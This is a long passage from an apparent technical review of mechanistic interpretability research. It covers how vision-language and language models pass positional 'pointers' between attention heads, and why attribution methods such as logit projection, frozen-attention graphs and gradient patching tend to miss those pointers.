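Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that VLMs use visual space as a content-independent scaffold for binding an object's features together. They compare this to visual indexing theory in cognitive science, in which people track objects with indices that don't depend on what the objects look like. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* that the earlier study showed that a code for an object's order reaches the last token from the image tokens, but didn't show which part of the model creates the code.

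Cui and colleagues found that most of it comes from the vision encoder. Their simplest images show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the question asks for the colour of the square on a given side of another. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the last token gave the familiar sequence of results. It had no effect up to layer 19. In layers 20 to 22, it made the model answer with the colour at the counterfactual position, and in later layers with the counterfactual colour.

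Cui and colleagues then trained probes to read each square's place from its image tokens, directly after the vision encoder. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, and on the empty background their predictions formed consistent strips aligned with the squares. To test whether the model uses this place information, they swapped it between the left and right sides while keeping the colours where they were. Replacing only the tokens that cover the squares didn't reliably change the answer, but replacing the whole strips, including the background, switched the answer to the colour on the other side.

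This differs from the pattern in the language models from earlier sections, where an address usually sits on one token or a few neighbouring ones. An experimenter who patches only the tokens that show an object could wrongly conclude that the image tokens have no address.

The language model can also create the code itself. Cui and colleagues removed the place information from the encoder's output by replacing each square with one from an image where it appeared alone in the centre, and the background with one from an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above chance. Patching only the tokens that cover the squares, at layers 11 to 20, now changed the answer, so the language model had built a local code. The researchers regard this code as a backup.

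The encoder's code also matters in photographs. Cui and colleagues used images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They asked about the spatial relation between two objects in an image and amplified the directions that their probes had found, doing so in all image tokens.

| | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a change | 53% | 60% |
| With random directions amplified | 57% | 65% |
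| With the place directions amplified | 72% | 82% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose a separate amplification strength for each image, but they report that the gains persist when they choose the strength on other images. The comparison with random directions is good evidence that a weak place code causes some of the models' spatial mistakes.

### Heads found by where they look

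In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave that name to heads that read the image region a VLM is describing. They found these heads without patching, by asking Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel of six-panel comic strips and ranking its heads by how much they attended to that panel. Then they forced the top 100 heads to attend to a chosen panel. The model described that panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. Doing the same to random heads didn't redirect the description, and doing it to all heads made the output incoherent.

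Forcing attention in this way shows that the heads determine what the model describes, but it bypasses whatever normally directs them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* identifies the pointer in the heads' queries that normally directs them, and the heads that put it there.

Of the 32 gaze heads found by patching, 23 are also among the 100 found by attention, but the 32 had more effect on the letter task. Patching queries moved the answer to the other panel in 74.0% of cases for the 32 heads and 64.2% for the 100. Patching image values transferred the letter in 93.7% of cases for the 32 and 50.0% for the 100. Part of this difference comes from the task, because describing a comic requires more kinds of content than reading a letter. When heads were ranked by attention on the letter task itself, patching the top 100 transferred the letter almost as often as patching the 32, but patching their queries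 still had less effect.

An attention ranking is much worse at finding the rest of the mechanism. Only four of the 16 relay heads are among the 100. This makes sense because relay heads pick up the pointer from a word in the question, so their attention to the image is not much help in identifying them.

### Other models and photographs

The researchers repeated the search for heads in three other sizes of Qwen3-VL. The first three rows of the table show how often the patch moved the answer to the expected panel.

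| Test | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads' outputs patched | 86.0% | 93.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| Relay heads read the run with the binding patch | 84.5% | 95.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Gaze heads' queries patched | 63.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Answers kept with the relay heads blocked from the text | 3.0% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 100.0% |
| Answers kept with the gaze heads blocked from the image | 25.5% | 95.5% | 88.2% | 100.0% |
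| Patched comma acts as a cursor, best layer | 22% | 53% | 98.4% | 100% |

The pointer appears in models of every size tested, but how much they depend on the identified heads varies widely. The smallest model mostly fails without its gaze heads, while the largest performs just as well when either the gaze heads or the relay heads are blocked. The selected relay heads are also a much smaller share of the largest model (16 of 4,096 heads), so blocking them removes less of the model. The cursor is clear only in the two larger models.

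Evidence from other model families is less detailed because the researchers patched whole vectors and blocked attention without searching for specific heads. A pointer at the colon determined the answer in 65.5% to 84.0% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3 and Pixtral, but in only 30.5% in Gemma 3 and 38.5% in Idefics3, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Gemma 3 and Idefics3 may spread the pointer over several tokens. Gemma 3 still showed a clear cursor, as did InternVL3 and Pixtral, while LLaVA-OneVision and Idefics3 couldn't do the list task.

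Gandikota and Bau found a similar division when they redirected attention. Redirection worked in 62.7% to 68.7% of cases in Ovis1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5, but in only 8.3% to 39.0% in Bunny and two older LLaVA models. In the first group, the vision encoder was trained together with the language model, while in the second it was kept frozen. Bunny and Ovis fall in different groups even though they start from the same encoder. A frozen encoder might produce addresses that the language model can't use as well, which would fit the results of Cui and colleagues. But the models also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

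The mechanism in Qwen3-VL-8B works without the strip of panels. When shapes were scattered over a blank canvas, the same binding, relay and gaze heads moved the pointer in 97.5%, 95.5% and 90.0% of cases, respectively, so a place can't just be a panel number. The cursor also works without an image. When the researchers described the panels in text, patching a comma again made the model skip an item, and seven of the 16 heads found for this version were binding heads.

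The exact route depends on the wording. When two more sentences followed the shape word, patching the binding heads at that word alone moved the pointer in only 52.0% of cases. Also patching them at the later tokens of the question raised this to 87.0%. A circuit diagram that places the pointer on one word would be wrong for the longer question.

For photographs, the evidence is strong for the pointer and weaker for the cursor. When the researchers drew the shapes and letters on top of COCO photographs, patching the binding heads moved the pointer in 96.7% of cases. They also asked ordinary questions such as "What animals are in this image?" and kept only the 64.4% of images where the first two answers matched labelled objects. When the comma couldn't attend to the first answer, the model named the same object again in 79.6% of lists. The gaze heads at the comma attended more to the next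 object than to the previous one in 83.6% of lists.

These results show that the model uses its written answers to keep track of its progress, but not that it stores a position. On photographs it doesn't read from left to right. The object further left came first in only 53.1% of pairs, while the larger one came first in 70.8%. So "everything up to here" has no obvious meaning on photographs, and the patch that distinguished a position from a count or a set has no equivalent for ordinary photographs yet. Independent replication would also help, since David Bau is an author of three of the four studies discussed here.

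## Attribution methods that overlook pointers

Patching heads one at a time, as the researchers did to find the gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, requires about 230,000 runs of the model for 1,152 heads and 200 pairs of inputs. Testing smaller components this way takes far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run.

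Researchers often rely on attribution methods, which use one or a few runs of the model to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. Several common methods follow content through the model, so they can give little or no credit to a signal that only changes where a later head attends.

### Projecting a head's output onto the vocabulary

A language model computes its logits by multiplying the final residual stream vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to a single head's output o shows which words the head favours directly. If u_y is the row for token y, and we again leave normalisation aside, the head's contribution to that token's logit is

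u_y · o

This is a good measure for a Name Mover Head, which writes the name that the model outputs. But a pointer is a code for a later head to read, so projecting it may produce meaningless words.

In the toy model with three cells, the rows of the unembedding matrix are the letter vectors, and head A writes p_2. The dot product of p_2 with every letter vector is zero, so head A seems to contribute nothing, and R is attributed entirely to head B. But without head A's output, head B's query is zero, so head B attends equally to all three cells, and K, R and T each get a logit of one third.

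*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* presents a recent method built on this projection. The method counts a head as useful for retrieval only if it reads from the right position and writes an update aligned with the answer. This criterion suits heads that fetch a payload, but heads that supply the pointer, such as the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small, can't meet it.

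A projection can still reveal a pointer if it uses the later head's queries and keys instead of the vocabulary. The output o of a sending head changes the receiving head's attention score for position j by

(W_Q o) · (W_K x_j) / √d_h

which ranks positions rather than words. For head A in the toy model, it gives 0, 10 and 0 for the three cells. The difficulty is that the experimenter has to choose a receiving head first. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and a sender can overlap with a receiver's queries without mattering to the result.

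### Attention maps

An attention map shows the weights A_ij, but position j contributes A_ij W_OV x_j to a head's output, which also depends on the value W_OV x_j. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A position with a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

Large attention weights with little effect are common. Franco and Crovella note that GPT-2's heads normally put their weight on the first token of a text when they have nothing useful to add. Their analysis excludes these cases.

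*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post from June 2026, describes a toy model that has to output the bit stored at a given address. With a small memory, the attention maps were easy to read. One layer gathered the address, and the next attended sharply to the right cell. With a larger memory, the final position's attention hardly concentrated on that cell for most addresses. The model still used the right cell, as shown by flipping bits in memory. Flipping the bit in that cell changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time.

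To find the mechanism, the post's author took a run with the addressed bit flipped and restored the original residual stream at one layer and position at a time. The patches showed the bit's value moving from its cell to the output position over several layers. This is convincing evidence about the payload, but it can't reveal the pointer because both runs use the same address. Any activation that depends only on the address is identical in both, so patching it changes nothing. Tracing the pointer would require a second run with a different address.

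In large models, an attention map can also mislead because earlier heads may have added information at a token that isn't visible in the token's text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that often attends to the odd one out among places. They tested it on 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, when one is actually in another. From the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any other city 98% of the time.

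In a text about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head attended from this "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote features for Zambia at "a". When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08.

Under the four conditions for a pointer, these features count as copied content used as a search term. But an address stored at "a" would not appear on the map either.

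### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

An attribution graph breaks down a model's computation on one prompt into steps that a person can read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build theirs with a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the transcoder's errors and the output logits. The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is

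a_s w_st

where a_s is the activity of feature s, and w_st adds up all the paths from s to t through OV circuits and residual connections.

The edges leading into a feature add up exactly only if features affect one another linearly. Attention weights depend nonlinearly on the input, so Ameisen and colleagues record the attention patterns on the prompt and treat them as constants. Elhage and colleagues did the same in their thought experiment with frozen patterns.

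The formula for a head's output shows what this step removes. A small change in the residual stream can alter the vectors at the attended positions, the attention weights, or both. The head's output then changes by approximately

Δoutput_i ≈ Σ_j A_ij W_OV Δx_j + Σ_j ΔA_ij W_OV x_j

The terms with Δx_j come from new content at the positions the head reads, and the terms with ΔA_ij come from reading different positions. Fixing attention sets every ΔA_ij to zero. A pointer at position i acts through the query there, so fixing attention removes its whole effect, unless the head also attends to position i and reads the pointer as content.

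In the toy pointing model, head A's signal is at the fourth position, and head B reads only the three cells. The edge from that signal to the answer therefore has weight zero, while the edge from the letter in cell 2 has weight of about 0.9999. The graph correctly shows where the model got R, but not why it chose R instead of K or T.

The same gap appears in real graphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and its original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this edge doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word.

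Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged this limitation from the start. In one example, a small 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has minimal influence on the output. They suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, but they can't confirm this from the graph.

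The usual quality scores don't reveal such omissions. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures how much of a computation a graph explains by the share of influence that passes through features rather than error nodes. In a graph with fixed attention, a pointer has no influence, so leaving it out doesn't lower the score. A graph of the toy pointing model could get a perfect score without including head A's signal.

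Fixed attention remains common in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it for language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it for Gemma-3-4b-it, so its graphs would omit any pointer to an image region. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, leaves the causes of attention patterns to future work as "a separate, harder problem".

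The omission does little harm when a behaviour doesn't depend on changes in attention. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how information from the first token of a split word reaches a later one. The effect ran almost entirely through the values of an early attention layer, and patching the queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. Running these patching tests first would show whether a graph with fixed attention is likely to miss something important.

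### Breaking attention scores into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs with what they call QK attributions. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Suppose sparse autoencoders break the vector at position i into f_1, f_2 and so on, and the vector at position j into g_1, g_2 and so on. Then

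s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b (W_Q f_a) · (W_K g_b) / √d_h

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reproduce.

In the toy pointing model, the fourth position contains the pointer p_2, and cell 2 contains both e(R) and the address p_2. The whole score of 10 comes from pairing the pointer with the address, since pairing the pointer with e(R) contributes nothing. The pointer and the address are both missing from the frozen graph.

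To connect these scores to the graph, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, which they call its head loading. For an edge from feature s at position j to feature t at position i, the loading of a head is

a_s a_t (v_t · W_OV v_s) A_ij

where a_s and a_t are the activities of the two features, and v_s and v_t are their directions. A large loading identifies a head worth examining, and the QK attributions then help explain the size of A_ij.

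Loadings are hard to compute for transcoder features, because an edge can run through a chain of heads in several layers. At each layer of GPT-2 small, the edge can go through any of 12 heads or skip the layer, so there are 13^10 routes through ten layers, or about 138 billion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. But effects that pass through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and the resulting graph may apply only to the prompt being analyzed.

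In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". The graphs trace the "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong inputs from "banana", so those inputs don't explain why the answers differ.

The head loadings showed that different heads carry these inputs. Kamath and colleagues call the two groups concordance heads and discordance heads. The QK attributions then showed how the colour in the query and the fruit in the key affect each group's attention.

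| Pair of features | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| yellow and banana | raises the score | lowers the score |
| red and banana | lowers the score | raises the score |

The researchers tested this explanation by keeping the yellow prompt but weakening a feature for yellow and strengthening one for red in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. Given "18+5=23?", they match "5" with a feature for numbers that are five apart, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first computes the sum.

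In the banana circuit, the queries contain a colour and the heads check whether it fits the fruit, so no pointer is involved. The circuit shows that the method can find signals that influence where heads attend, but a feature's label isn't enough to establish that such a signal encodes a position.

### What QK attributions still miss

QK attributions explain one position's score, but the attention that position gets also depends on the other positions' scores. If one position scores 10 and another scores 0, the first gets nearly all the attention. If both score 10, each gets half, although the attributions for the first position are the same. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for the competing positions too, but they have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. Luger and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem. Their tool examines one pair of tokens at a time, so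 it couldn't reveal a head that attends to one kind of item if it is present and to another kind if it isn't.

Rotary embeddings add a further difficulty, because they make part of the score depend on position information that isn't in the residual stream and therefore isn't in any feature. Kamath and colleagues expect their approach to extend to models with rotary embeddings, but they ignored position in their analysis of "Aunt Sally" and acknowledge that it could matter if the text mentioned several aunts. The formula could in principle capture an ordering ID stored in the residual stream, but it would need an extension to explain a head that finds its target by distance.

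The features are also incomplete. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the QK attributions showed that some heads attend to the answer with a "correct answer" feature. The researchers couldn't work out in detail how the model creates this feature, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

Attributions for individual examples also don't establish a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the tokenizer splits into those two tokens. The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

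Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to replace attention heads with simpler units. In *Progress on Attention*, they trained multi-token transcoders, whose features move between tokens along combinations of the original heads' attention patterns. These features show what attention moves, but they can't explain why the heads attend where they do, because they reuse the model's own attention patterns.

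*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement called Lorsa, which learns its own QK circuits. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa with transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, the interface lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. Researchers can therefore look for pointers in an open model without building the tools first. But Luger and colleagues caution that Lorsa's QK circuits are hard to interpret because they still have many dimensions.

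Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes additional training that makes most attention connections inactive. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution on an edge. Anyone using the sparse model to study the original would still have to check that the training didn't change the mechanism.

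### Finding signals in the attention matrices

Franco and Crovella decompose attention scores in GPT-2 small without using trained features. Their method identifies earlier heads that wrote along the few directions that account for a score, so it doesn't miss a pointer just because the pointer has no direct effect on the logits.

Selecting directions makes a large difference. When Franco and Crovella used the full outputs of earlier heads to explain the attention of Name Mover Head 10.0, many heads seemed important, and the known connections didn't stand out. When they used only the selected directions, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 stood out clearly. For Name Mover Head 9.9, the method also highlighted heads 7.3 and 7.9.

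They then traced the circuit backwards from the three Name Mover Heads on 256 sentences. At each step, they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the total contribution. After they reduced the graph to its most frequent edges, 52% of its heads were also in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the graph included 69% of that circuit's heads. The heads outside that circuit aren't necessarily errors, because the trace was meant to find heads that affect attention, while Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the answer.

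To test individual connections, Franco and Crovella removed a signal from the residual stream or added more of it. Removing it almost always made the model worse at the task, and adding more had the opposite effect. The changes to the residual stream were tiny. When they altered only the input to one later head, the vectors before and after usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999. An experimenter who looks only for large changes in the residual stream could therefore miss small signals that affect performance.

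The method misses signals that direct attention away from a place because it follows only positive contributions to a score. It also follows them only from heads that give more than half their attention to one token. Franco and Crovella acknowledge that negative contributions are important in determining when a head doesn't attend. The position signal in GPT-2 small works partly by lowering attention to the first "John", so a trace that starts from the attention to "Mary" can miss part of the reason the head isn't attending to "John". The method also leaves out the MLPs, which could transform a pointer between the sender and the receiver.

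Two later papers support this approach. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* isolates signals with a provable causal relationship to attention patterns, and still needs only a single run. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) presents evidence that the directions from such a decomposition tend to match the features a head uses, provided the model represents those features linearly.

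### Gradients and saturated attention

Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching. Instead of running the model again for every component n, it multiplies the difference between the component's two activations by the gradient of the measured output L:

estimate = (n_counterfactual − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

Gradient-based attribution estimates the effect of every component for a pair of inputs using two forward passes and one backward pass. But the gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. A pointer can move a head's attention completely from one position to another, so the estimate can miss its effect.

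To see how far off the estimate can be, suppose that a head's effect on the logit difference is

o = Σ_j A_j v_j

where v_j is the effect the head would have if it attended only to position j. Raising the score s_j increases the weight A_j and takes weight away from the other positions. For softmax,

dA_j/ds_j = A_j (1 − A_j),  dA_m/ds_j = −A_m A_j for m ≠ j

Multiplying each change in weight by the matching v and adding them up gives

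do/ds_j = A_j v_j − A_j Σ_m A_m v_m = A_j (v_j − o)

The product A_j(v_j − o) is close to zero for every position when a head attends almost entirely to one of them, because v_j is nearly equal to o at the attended position and A_j is tiny everywhere else.

Take two positions with weights of 0.999 and 0.001. Let the first favour "Mary", with v_1 = 1, and the second favour "John", with v_2 = −1. The head's effect is then 0.998, and the derivatives are

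0.999 × (1 − 0.998) ≈ 0.002,  0.001 × (−1 − 0.998) ≈ −0.002

The two scores differ by ln(999), or about 6.907. If a new pointer swaps them, the head's effect reverses to −0.998, a change of −1.996. The linear estimate of this change is

−6.907 × 0.002 + 6.907 × (−0.002) ≈ −0.028

or about 1.4% of the true change. The estimate gets worse as attention becomes sharper.

| Weight on the attended position | True change after the swap | Linear estimate | Share of the true change |
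|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.39 | 97% |
| 0.9 | −1.60 | −0.79 | 49% |
| 0.99 | −1.96 | −0.18 | 9% |
| 0.999 | −1.996 | −0.028 | 1.4% |
| 0.9999 | −1.9996 | −0.0037 | 0.2% |

So the more precisely a head follows its pointer, the lower the pointer's estimated effect. The estimate can also be too high. If the head starts with equal weights and the patch moves them to 0.999 and 0.001, the estimate is about 3.5 times too large. Overestimates are less serious because researchers usually check the highest-ranked components with full patching afterwards, whereas they may never check a component with a falsely low estimate.

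Kramár and colleagues found this problem in practice when they compared the estimates with full patching on Pythia-12B, an open language model, using prompts about which country a named city is in. The estimates ranked many components with large effects far too low, especially queries and keys, and many of these had caused large changes in attention.

Their correction recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then uses the gradient only for the steps after it. In the example with two positions, the weights change by −0.998 and 0.998, and the gradients with respect to the weights are simply v_1 and v_2. The estimate becomes

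−0.998 × 1 + 0.998 × (−1) = −1.996

which is exactly right here, although later layers can still introduce errors in a real model. Correcting all the queries and keys costs less than two extra runs. On the city prompts, this accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. Kramár and colleagues added a separate correction for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

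The softmax correction only partly solves the problem for pointers, because it applies to the receiving head's queries and keys but not to the sending head's output. The estimate for that output still uses the ordinary gradient, which passes back through the receiving head's saturated softmax. In the toy pointing model, the corrected method would show that head B's query matters but would still give head A a score near zero. An experimenter could find head A by using path patching to test which earlier heads change head B's query.

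Kramár and colleagues also provide a general check for components the method has missed. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and calculate an upper limit on the effect any one of them could have. The calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. But if a subset includes both a pointer and its address, the patched versions may still match, and the answer may not change.

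## What a circuit diagram can claim when heads pass pointers

Even when researchers have found every head that matters for a behaviour, the diagram they draw of it can mislead. A circuit diagram usually has an arrow from each head to the heads it affects. For three of the heads that complete the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, it looks like this:

3.0 → 8.6 → 9.9 → "Mary"

The signal from head 8.6 doesn't need to contain "Mary", since S-Inhibition outputs from a sentence about Anna and Paul also made the model answer "Mary". The diagram nonetheless looks like a chain that passes "Mary" from one head to the next.

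### Three labels for each arrow

An arrow into a head can stand for an effect on that head's queries, keys or values. A diagram with two arrows between heads could therefore describe nine different circuits. Ruling out the wrong ones requires labelling each arrow with the input it enters, the tokens involved and the information it carries.

| From | To | Input | Tokens | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
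| Head 3.0 | Head 8.6 | values | from the second "John" to the final "to" | where the first "John" is |
| Head 8.6 | Head 9.9 | queries | at the final "to" | where the first "John" is, and the name "John" |
| Vectors at "Mary" and the first "John" | Head 9.9 | keys | at those two names | the addresses |
| Vector at "Mary" | Head 9.9 | values | from "Mary" to the final "to" | the name "Mary" |
| Head 9.9 | Output | none | at the final "to" | the name "Mary" |

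The third and fourth rows have no arrow in the short diagram, although the fourth supplies the answer. If we change "Mary" to "Anna" at the name's own token after head 8.6 has run, the labelled circuit predicts "Anna", while a chain that passes along the name itself predicts "Mary".

No single label identifies a pointer. The position signal and the token signal enter the same queries at the same token, so only the last column distinguishes them. Filling it in requires a patching experiment or a method such as QK attributions.

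*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) produces many of these labels automatically. Its method traces why a head attends to a token. Each edge records whether a signal acts on the query side or the key side, and a language model describes the signal from texts in which it is strong. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions fitted those texts significantly better than random ones, but in Gemma-2 2B only 31% did. The edges explain only attention, so an effect that enters only through values, as in the first row of the table, would be missing.

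### Circuit discovery with positions

Many automatic methods ignore token positions and add up an edge's estimated effects over the whole text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting errors. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of zero, and an edge with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

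Both errors are common on the names task in GPT-2 small. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges in a way that avoids cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.9% when they used a different sample of sentences. Avoiding the second error changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a different sample.

Their method gives every head a separate node at each token. Within a token, edges run from earlier components to a head's query, key or value input. Between tokens, a head at token t has three edges from each token t′ that it can read: one for the value at t′, one for the key at t′, and one for the effect of the query on the score of t′ alone. For this last edge, the method replaces a single score with

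q_t* · k_t′ / √d_h

where q_t* is the query from the counterfactual run, and leaves all the other scores unchanged. It then recomputes the softmax and the head's output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient of the measured result. In the names circuit, this could separate the signal's effect on the score of "Mary" from its effect on the score of the first "John".

Recomputing the softmax avoids the error that saturated attention causes at this step, but it can still give too low a score to the head that sends the pointer, as Kramár and colleagues' correction can.

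Texts of different lengths need a further step, because token 5 may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each text into labelled spans, such as "first name" or "action", and call the list of spans a schema. They add up an edge's scores within each span and average the results over the texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and applied the schemas. It worked best when it was also given information about which tokens most influenced the model being studied, and the resulting circuits were about as good as those from schemas written by people.

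Haklay and colleagues tested the method in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on three tasks. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", circuits with positions matched GPT-2 small as closely as circuits without positions did, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. On the other tasks, circuits with positions also matched closely at much smaller sizes. Part of this gain is built in, because a circuit without positions has to include an edge at every token or at none.

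Schemas require every text to have the same spans in the same order. This limitation matters for pointers because "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" need separate schemas and produce separate circuits. A single span covering both names would avoid this but would mix their signals. The method also leaves the last label blank because it finds where an edge matters but not what it carries.

### Why a pointer circuit might transfer

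If a circuit uses a pointer, it should work with new content but depend on the layout of the text, meaning the number and order of the items and the words that join them. The argument has six steps:

1. The signal that selects the answer encodes a place, and it stays the same when other items take the same places.
2. The heads that compute this signal can do so for the new items.
3. The fetching head can copy the new items.
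4. The circuit should therefore work on new items in the same layout.
5. The code distinguishes only some places, as "after 'and'" does.
6. In a layout with other places, the circuit may therefore fetch the wrong item.

The first step follows from the definition of a pointer, but the second and third depend on the particular heads. The names circuit, for example, needs a repeated name to compute its signal. The fifth step also varies between models, because an ordering ID still works when someone adds filler text, but a distance in tokens may not.

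"The circuit transfers" is also ambiguous. It can mean that, on a new task, the model uses the same heads, connects them in the same way, or sends the same signals between them.

### From names to colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is the names task. The second describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour.

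Using path patching, they selected the most important 2% of heads at each stage of each circuit. Of the 32 heads selected across the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. The same late heads copied names in one task and colours in the other, which supports the third step of the argument. But preliminary work on other tasks, such as naming a country's capital, found almost no overlap.

The circuits differ mainly in how they direct the copying heads. The names circuit has three inhibition heads, which direct attention away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head, which lowers that name's logit. The colours circuit has three "content gatherer" heads, which read from the question which object it is about and pass that information to the copying heads. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as choosing one of the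 three colours at random.

Without intervention, GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
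|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The negative mover head | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. The copying heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as the names circuit predicts. This shows that the later part of the circuit works on new content once it receives the right signal. But the experimenters had to know the wrong colours to force attention to them, so the result doesn't show that the model could find them itself.

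The experiment doesn't show that this signal is a pointer. A head that attends to "black" can pass on the colour, its place or both. One of the three inhibition heads also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, which doesn't require a pointer. An experimenter could separate colour from place by taking the inhibition heads' outputs from a text with other colours in the same places, as Wang and colleagues did with names.

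One of the copying heads attends too much to "brown" and causes many errors, so the copying isn't completely independent of content. The reuse may also be specific to this model. In a preliminary test on GPT-2 Large and XL, the heads with the largest direct effects on the two tasks showed no clear overlap. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure how similar two circuits are.

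### When both names repeat

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* changes the prompt's structure instead. In one version, "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, so both names occur twice. Another version adds a third mention of Mary. If the original circuit only avoids the repeated name, it should fail on these prompts.

The table gives the logit difference between the right and the wrong name.

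| Text | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John is named twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Both are named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| John is named twice and Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit works on the new texts and favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The researchers traced this to their test method. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value, and the original circuit includes the Duplicate Token Heads only at the second "John". The test therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated, which is why the circuit favours "Mary" over "John". In the full model, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary".

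The position labels caused this error. "The second mention of the giver" is useful only to someone who already knows who the giver is. If the label had been "any repeated name", the circuit would have included both signals and the conflict between them.

The researchers found all 26 original heads again when they looked for circuits on the new texts. Each extra mention of Mary added ten edges to the original 110, so the edge overlap was 92% with two mentions and 85% with three. These percentages partly reflect the method, because the researchers started from the original circuit and added to it. But they also found the same heads in a new search with path patching.

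The same early heads helped the right answer at the second "John" and worked against it at the second "Mary". These effects could cancel out in a method that adds up effects over tokens.

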